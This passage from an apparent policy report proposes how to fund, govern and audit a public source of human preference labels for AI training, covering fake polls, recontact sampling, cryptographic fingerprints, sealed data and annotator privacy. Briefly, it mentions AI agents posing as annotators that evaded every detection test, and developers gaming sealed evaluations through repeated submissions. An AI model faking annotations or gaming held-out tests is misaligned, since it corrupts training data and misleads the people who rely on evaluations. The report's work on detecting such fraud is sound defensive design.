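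A chartered nonprofit is further from the president than a federal agency is, but it is not necessarily safer. Congress created the Corporation for Public Broadcasting in 1967 as a private nonprofit, partly to keep politicians away from programming, and funded it two years in advance. But the corporation still depended on a single source of money, and in July 2025 Congress canceled $1.1 billion that it had already approved. On August 1 the corporation announced that it would close.

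Universities have experience running long surveys. The American National Election Studies, now based at Michigan and Stanford, has interviewed voters since 1948. But universities rely on federal grants. In April 2025 the Trump administration froze more than $2 billion in grants to Harvard after the university rejected its demands, and a judge did not rule the cuts unlawful until September. Many computer science departments also receive money from AI companies. A consortium would spread the risk across several universities, though the same funders may support all of them.

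International bodies can lose their independence too. In 2021 the World Bank ended *Doing Business*, its ranking of countries' business rules, after a law firm found that staff had altered data to improve China's ranking under pressure from senior bank officials. The staff made the changes while the bank was seeking more capital from its members, including China. Kristalina Georgieva, one of the officials named, disputed the findings. A source that published labels from China and the United States side by side could expect pressure from both countries.

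A levy addresses the money problem best. Since 2002, American public companies have had to pay fees to support the Financial Accounting Standards Board, the private organization that writes their accounting rules. Before that, the board relied partly on voluntary contributions from accountants and businesses. But a levy needs a law, and the companies that pay it would lobby over its terms. On the earlier estimates, recruitment, labels and quality checks for the example preference source would cost between $1.2 million and $7.3 million, before salaries. That is small by the industry's standards, since the higher figure is less than 4% of what Google alone reportedly planned to pay Scale in 2025. An endowment of about $180 million, paying out 4% a year, would also cover the higher figure, and nobody could put pressure on the source by threatening to cut its annual budget.

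The most promising host for the data source is a nonprofit funded by a levy or endowment, with a board that no single group can fill. Long, staggered terms aren't enough, because a president who picks all nine members of a board with six-year terms can still replace six of them in four years. If the government picks only three members and other bodies, such as universities and civil-society groups, pick the rest, the government's picks can never form a majority. The board should be able to dismiss the director only for stated misconduct, by a two-thirds vote, and should have to publish its reasons.

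This choice roughly fits the limited evidence on what Americans would accept. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,000 US adults about who should oversee the most powerful AI systems. The six options were no oversight, a company, the American government, another country's government, a partnership of several countries, and a public-private partnership. Respondents preferred the two kinds of partnership, though they also thought it very important for the United States to lead in AI.

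The survey suggests that many Americans want control to be shared, but it was about overseeing powerful systems, which is a different job from collecting opinions about chatbots' answers. Respondents also chose among broad types of organization. A "public-private partnership" might be a nonprofit that developers fund through a levy, or a company that Meta half owns. The survey doesn't show which arrangement would keep Americans' trust after the first unpopular result.

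### A preference has no tax record

Human preference data can't be checked against independent records the way official statistics can. BLS can check its monthly jobs survey against unemployment insurance tax records, which cover nearly all jobs, and Cavallo could check Argentina's inflation figures against supermarket prices. Jobs and prices exist whether or not anyone asks about them. There is no such record of how many Americans prefer a cautious answer about gun control, so a corrupt director could move that figure from 48% to 53% and no independent data would expose the change.

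Comparing a panel's answers with election results and official counts can show whether the panel represents the public on other subjects, but a director could leave those answers alone and alter only the labels. Developers might not notice, because a reward model trained on altered labels would still predict other altered labels well.

The nearest substitute for a tax record is a second measurement by people who don't answer to the same director. Another institution, with its own funders, could recruit 200 people by mail and have each of them give 50 labels, enough to cover 2,000 of the example source's political comparisons with five labels each. Under the earlier assumptions about how similar one person's labels are, this would measure a difference between the two panels, such as how often people choose the answer friendlier to one party, to within about 2 percentage points. The letters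 would cost about $12,000 and the labels $10,000 to $100,000.

A gap of 5 points would be a reason to investigate but wouldn't prove tampering, because the two institutions might have recruited different kinds of people. Agreement wouldn't prove that both were right, because the panels would share the same bias if people who distrust AI refused both invitations. Publicly available prices exposed Argentina's inflation figures as false, but a second panel can only show whether two groups of willing people gave different answers.

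## Audit, disclosure and confidentiality in practice

On October 20, 2026, the polling firm Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had invented nearly all of its election polls. The fake polls had circulated since June, and several websites that collect and average polls had listed them alongside genuine ones. The case shows that outsiders with the raw data can sometimes determine whether anyone answered a survey at all.

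### How an aggregator caught Wedgewood

The polling firm Wedgewood passed the usual vetting. Greenwood (2026) reports in *'It's Misinformation'* that it answered questions from *The New York Times* about its staff, methods and funding. Radcliffe, Morris and Burton (2026) say in *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data* that their aggregator, FiftyPlusOne, also questioned the firm and confirmed that one of its two named pollsters had worked in the industry. In October, a source gave them evidence of fraud, so they asked for the raw data from a poll of Mississippi's Senate race.

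The sample was suspiciously close to representative even before weighting. It was 67% white and 31% Black, not far from the state's estimated 60% and 37%. Its design effect, the factor by which weighting reduces the effective sample size, was only 1.18, compared with 2.4 for a large academic election survey in 2024 and about 1.4 for Pew's August survey, described earlier.

FiftyPlusOne then paid $900 for 600 real interviews through Pollfish, the supplier that Wedgewood said it had used. Clement (2026), in *Another fraudulent pollster is out of business*, reports that this sample was 48% white and 48% Black. The strongest evidence came from two columns that poll readers never see:

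| Column | Real Pollfish data | Wedgewood's data |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent ID | Nine or ten digits, about half with a hyphen in front | Nine digits, no hyphens |
| Transaction number | Rises with the time each person finished | Unrelated to time |

Pollfish confirmed that the real pattern was normal. When FiftyPlusOne asked Wedgewood for comment, the firm confessed and called its polls an "experimental project". It maintained that one poll, in Nebraska, was genuine.

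By then the false numbers had spread. The aggregator Decision Desk HQ removed 17 Wedgewood polls. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) found 869 answers from AI platforms that quoted Wedgewood's figures between July 24 and October 20.

If Wedgewood had published only totals, none of this evidence would have been available. A public source that published only totals would be asking people to trust the part of its work that is easiest to invent. It should therefore let outsiders examine individual records, including columns that seem unimportant, such as ID numbers and completion times. But FiftyPlusOne has now told future forgers what to copy, and anyone can buy a small genuine sample to imitate, so a source also needs checks that work against a careful forger.

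### What to disclose

Pollsters already have a list of what to disclose, set by their professional body, the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR). Its *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices*, amended in June 2026, requires researchers to publish 12 items with any result, such as who paid for the work and how they found respondents. The last item covers any use of AI, and under the code researchers shouldn't call AI-generated data a "poll" or "survey". Researchers must supply further details, such as how they manage a panel, within 30 days of a request. They should also share data stripped of identifying details, but may withhold it for up to a year.

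Survey organizations can show that they follow these rules by joining AAPOR's *Transparency Initiative*, which is free and voluntary. Two reviewers check two of the applicant's reports for the required items, and a committee checks two more every two years. AAPOR doesn't judge the quality of the methods.

Disclosure rules stop careless frauds. In August 2026, a company called Median Strategies also released invented polls, but didn't say who ran the company. According to PBS News' *What to know about the fake election poll numbers*, the *Times* and FiftyPlusOne left those polls out because Median Strategies ignored their requests for more information. Wedgewood's polls were included because it answered the questions with lies.

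A matching list for preference data would need some changes:

| Item | What the source should publish with each release | AAPOR's rule for surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | The list it sampled from, its invitation letters and whom it couldn't reach | At release |
| Response rate | The rate at every stage, and all of them multiplied together | On request |
| Instructions | Every version, with the training and quizzes | At release |
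| Interface | Screenshots and a working copy of the form | Wording at release; screenshots encouraged |
| Pay | The rate, any bonuses and the typical time taken | Payment details at release; no rule on time taken |
| Prompts | Where they came from, how the source chose them and any edits | Question wording at release |
| Models | The name, version and settings of the model behind each answer | No direct equivalent |
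| Exclusions | How many people, labels and comparisons it removed, and why | At release |
| Weights | The traits and population figures used, and the effective sample size | Method at release |
| Funders | Every funder and amount, and any developer that submitted answers | Names at release |

The first release should include the annotation interface, because layout alone changed the labels in the experiment by Kern and colleagues. It should also describe exclusions in detail, since a filter like HelpSteer3's can remove most of the disagreement among annotators. The source should keep the excluded labels available so that others can put them back and see what changes. It shouldn't use AAPOR's one-year delay, because developers may have replaced the models by then.

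### Contacting people again

Statistical agencies have long had to deal with interviewers who save time by making up interviews. The agencies' main defense is the reinterview, in which someone else contacts a sample of the households and asks a few questions to confirm that the interviews happened.

In *Using Statistical Models for Sample Design of a Reinterview Program*, Li, Brick and colleagues studied this check in the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the US unemployment rate. The Census Bureau reinterviewed about 2% of cases. Of roughly 45,000 cases chosen at random between January 2004 and June 2006, it confirmed only about 0.09% as falsified, and another 0.15% remained under suspicion after a full investigation.

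Random checks find few falsified interviews when falsification is rare, so Li, Brick and colleagues looked for predictors of it. Falsification was less likely among experienced interviewers, and interviews finished in the scheduled week had less than half the odds of being falsified. The U.S. Census Bureau's *2010 Census Nonresponse Followup Quality Profile* reports that the Bureau selected 1.9 million cases for reinterview and found that 1,419 census takers had falsified 12,912 of them. Falsification rates were higher in samples that targeted unusual work than in the random sample.

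A public source needs both kinds of check. Targeted checks catch more fakes, but only a random sample can show how common they are. The size of the random sample follows from a short calculation. If 1% of the example source's annotators are fake, each person contacted has a 99% chance of being real, and the chance that all n of them are real is 0.99ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one fake, that number must be no more than 0.05:

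n = log(0.05) / log(0.99) = 298.1, or 299 people

| Share of annotators who are fake | Recontacts needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.3% | 998 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If fake annotators were as rare as confirmed fakes in the Current Population Survey, recontacting 299 annotators would find at least one fake only 24% of the time. Finding none would still be good evidence that fewer than 1% of annotators were fake.

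The calculation assumes that the auditor finds out the truth about everyone selected. Savage's *Moving from Decentralized to Centralized Reinterview* shows that the completion rate for reinterviews in the national crime survey fell from 79% in 2013 to 73% in 2016. At 73%, about 80 of 299 annotators would not respond. Invented annotators can't respond either, so the three or so in the sample would be hidden among those 80, and the auditor would have to follow up with all 80 by phone or in person. At $100 for each of the 299, the check would cost about $30,000.

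The auditor shouldn't work for the source. The Census Bureau moved reinterviews to a central team after an inspector general warned that supervisors might be biased when reporting their own staff. Even then, the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General found that the Bureau had missed its reinterview targets on some surveys and had failed to investigate discrepancies. The charter should therefore require the auditor to publish how many recontacts it completed and what happened to each suspicious case.

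At the example source, the auditor could write to each selected address and ask whether someone there took part, roughly when, and how much they received. It could also show the annotator three comparisons and ask which one they had judged. This would expose invented annotators but not real ones whom an attacker had paid to lie.

### Fingerprints and sealed data

Even when real people answered, someone may have changed their answers afterward. Morris, one of the FiftyPlusOne investigators, discussed a real pollster that admitted in August 2026 to reassigning respondents' vote choices. The public source could guard against this with a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that a program calculates from a file. With SHA-256, a common method, changing a single label produces a completely different code, and there is no publicly known way to make another file with the same code.

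1. When an annotator finishes a session, the form sends the labels to the source and a fingerprint of them to the auditor.
2. On the day collection ends, the source publishes a dated fingerprint of the whole dataset and another of the version it plans to release.
3. The auditor uses a public lottery drawing, held after that date, to choose whom to recontact. The source can't know in advance which records it will have to defend.
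4. After the release, anyone can recalculate the fingerprint of the public file. The auditor checks the full dataset against the fingerprints from the first step.

These steps would expose the insider discussed earlier, who edits the database, but they wouldn't expose data that was false from the start, since Wedgewood could have fingerprinted its invented polls too. The auditor would also have to inspect the form, because a dishonest source could program it to alter labels before fingerprinting them.

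Although simpler, giving all annotators a receipt to check their own labels in the published data would let a briber demand the receipt as proof that an annotator had labeled as the briber instructed. Designers of voting systems avoid receipts for the same reason.

The source should also seal part of the data by sending the auditor the labels on, say, 5,000 randomly chosen comparisons directly from the form and never publishing them. If a director then altered the other labels, the public and sealed parts would no longer match. About 1,000 of the sealed comparisons would be political. If two people's labels on the same comparison have a correlation of 0.2, the auditor could measure a difference between the two parts to within about 2 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a director moving the published figure from 48% to 53%.

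Developers could also test reward models on the sealed comparisons, knowing that no model had trained on them. The auditor would have to limit the number of tests, because a company that submitted hundreds of versions could gradually learn which answers score well. Sealing 5% of the labels gives up data worth $25,000 to $250,000 at the prices given earlier, and the public has to trust the auditor with that data.

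### Repeated collection and planted fakes

FiftyPlusOne used its $900 poll to learn what real data from that supplier looked like, not to find out who was ahead. The second panel proposed earlier, which would repeat 2,000 comparisons, could do the same for the public source if both contractors used the same form. Besides comparing which answers won, the auditor would compare how long people took, how often they clicked "can't judge" and how often they contradicted themselves. Real people are inconsistent in ways that a forger may not think to imitate. If one contractor's annotators repeated their choices 95% of the time and the other's only 70%, the auditor would ask the first contractor to explain the difference, which could come from forgery or from better training.

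None of these checks shows how many fakes the source misses. To measure that, outside testers could enroll fakes of their own, much as airport inspectors send mock weapons through security. Suppose they plant 60, including AI agents, duplicate accounts and people who paste everything into a chatbot, and the source catches 48. Its detection rate is 80%, with a margin of error from about 68% to 88%. If the source also removed 40 fakes that the testers hadn't planted, there were probably about 50 of those in all, and about 10 remain.

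This estimate is reliable only if the planted fakes closely resemble real ones. No test in the study by Zhang and colleagues detected the best agent, so an average over easy and hard cases could be falsely reassuring. The testers should report results for each type of fake separately. They should also keep a list of their accounts so that the source can delete the planted labels before release.

### Describing what the labels reward

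Even if every label is real, nobody can read 500,000 of them to see what they would teach a model. Several research groups have built tools that summarize a preference dataset in plain language. In one method, Inverse Constitutional AI, a language model proposes principles, such as "prefer the answer that admits uncertainty", that would explain the choices in a sample of comparisons. A model then applies each principle to every comparison, and a judge uses the principles to predict which answer people chose.

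*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on PRISM, Arena votes and a third dataset. An AI judge using the principles predicted 64.5% of the choices, compared with 50% for guessing. This result is better than it sounds because people are inconsistent. If they repeat their choices only 68% of the time, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, even a perfect tool could predict no more than 80%.

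A more serious problem is that the same principles can lead to different verdicts. When Clifford and colleagues replaced the AI judge with a simple majority vote among the principles, the two methods agreed only 73% of the time. Different language models also agreed only 73% of the time on which answer a principle favored, compared with 81% for the same model asked twice. Improving the principles raised agreement between models to 78%. A list of principles therefore leaves out much of what decides close cases.

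In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) instead used sparse autoencoders, the kind of network Shi and colleagues used to inspect a reward model, to find features of the text that predict which answer people prefer. Their method starts from patterns in the text rather than a chatbot's guesses about people's reasons, though someone still has to name each feature.

An auditor could run both kinds of tool on every release and compare the results by year, by contractor and between the public and sealed parts. If answers that flatter the user suddenly started winning more often, the auditor would test this with matched pairs of answers, as described earlier. These tools are useful for deciding what to investigate, but too unreliable for certifying that a dataset is clean.

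### Protecting the annotators

Records that help an auditor can also put annotators at risk, because an employer or a government might want to know who preferred which answer about immigration. In the United States, the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act covers answers that people give federal agencies under a promise of confidentiality for statistical use. Anyone who deliberately reveals them can face up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000.

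A nonprofit wouldn't automatically have this protection. A federal agency could appoint the nonprofit's staff as agents under the act, but it is debatable whether training a commercial chatbot counts as a statistical purpose. Without such a law, a court could order the source to hand over its records. Under AAPOR's code, a legal proceeding doesn't end a researcher's duty to protect participants, but the code can't override a court order. The safest arrangement is to keep names and addresses at one organization and labels at another, and to destroy the link between them as soon as payment and recontacts are finished.

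Removing names isn't enough to keep annotators anonymous. Suppose the source publishes each annotator's state, sex and party, along with six age groups, four levels of education and five racial groups. Those categories allow 36,000 combinations for 10,000 people, so many annotators would share their combination with no one else in the file. A stranger couldn't identify them, since each combination fits an average of about 7,000 American adults. But a neighbor who knew that someone was an annotator might find that person's record.

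Labels can also identify people. If the public file links each annotator's 50 labels, an annotator who posts screenshots of two comparisons may reveal their other 48 answers. Only four other people judged the first comparison, and there is a 99.8% chance that none of them also judged the second. A precise weight, such as 1.2874, links a person's labels almost as well as a name does.

The source can manage these risks by giving different users different data:

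| Tier | Who gets access | What they can see |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Prompts, answers and every label, with broad groups and rounded weights but nothing that links one person's labels |
| Registered | Researchers and developers who sign an agreement, on equal terms | Labels linked by a code, with more personal traits |
| Secure | Approved researchers, on the source's own computers | Exact weights, completion times and written explanations |
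| Audit | The independent auditor | Names and addresses for recontacts, the sealed data and the tests still in use |

PRISM publishes every rating with an anonymous profile, which is more useful to researchers than this public tier would be. Publishing that much is harder to justify for a permanent panel that answers political questions every year, because each release would add to what an intruder knows. Under AAPOR's code, researchers should now consider how AI could help identify participants. The source could hire a team to try to identify panel members using AI, and publish the success rate.

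### Other people's conversations

The people who write the prompts also need protection. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that OpenAI hired hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate possible replies. The contractors didn't see usernames, but they sometimes saw a summary of what ChatGPT remembered about the user, which could include where the user lived. Some users had asked ChatGPT to keep the conversation private. OpenAI said it runs a filter to remove personal information before contractors see the conversations, but acknowledged that sensitive details can get through.

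The risk would be greater at a public source, because anyone could copy the prompts and keep them forever. Suppose 5,000 of the example source's 100,000 prompts contain personal details and a filter catches 98% of those. The other 100 would be published. Having five annotators see each prompt could reduce that number. If the form had a button for reporting personal details, and each annotator independently noticed half of the problems, all five would miss only about 3 of the 100, though five strangers would still have read each one.

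The source should use only conversations whose authors have agreed to publication, and should show those authors the edited version before annotators see it. This excludes some of the most revealing prompts, including many about health. The source could pay people to write realistic substitutes for these, and would identify the substitutes in its disclosure list.

### Corrections and withdrawal

Some errors will still get through. Under AAPOR's code, researchers should correct them publicly, in a forum as similar as possible to the original, and make a good-faith effort to reach everyone who received the wrong version. For a dataset, this means giving every release a number and a list of changes, and never replacing a file without saying so. Developers would register which version they used so the source could notify them of corrections.

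Deleting data from a model is much harder than deleting it from a file, because training spreads the influence of each label across the whole model. The remedy should depend on why the data has to be deleted.

If an annotator simply changes their mind about taking part, the source can drop their 50 labels from the next release, and registered developers can leave them out of future training. Those labels are 0.01% of the total, so retraining existing models without them would be expensive and change almost nothing.

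If a prompt reveals someone's medical history, the source should take down every past and current version of the dataset that contains it and ask developers to delete their copies. A language model trained on the prompt might repeat it, so developers would also have to test for that and block the output or retrain the model. The source can enforce these steps through its agreements with registered users, but not with people who downloaded the public file.

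If a contractor turns out to have invented 100 annotators, developers should train a new reward model without those 5,000 labels and compare its scores with the old model's. If the two models rank answers almost identically, the AI system probably needs no repair. Otherwise, the developer would have to repeat the reinforcement learning, which costs far more. To make this comparison possible, developers should keep the data and settings from each training run.

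Withdrawal could also break the fingerprints, since removing one annotator's records changes the code for the whole file. To avoid this, the source can add a long random number to each record, so that nobody can guess the contents from the code, and fingerprint each record separately. It then fingerprints the list of codes. When an annotator withdraws, the source deletes their records and the random numbers but leaves the codes in the list. Outsiders can then count how many records the source has removed since the original release without learning what they contained.
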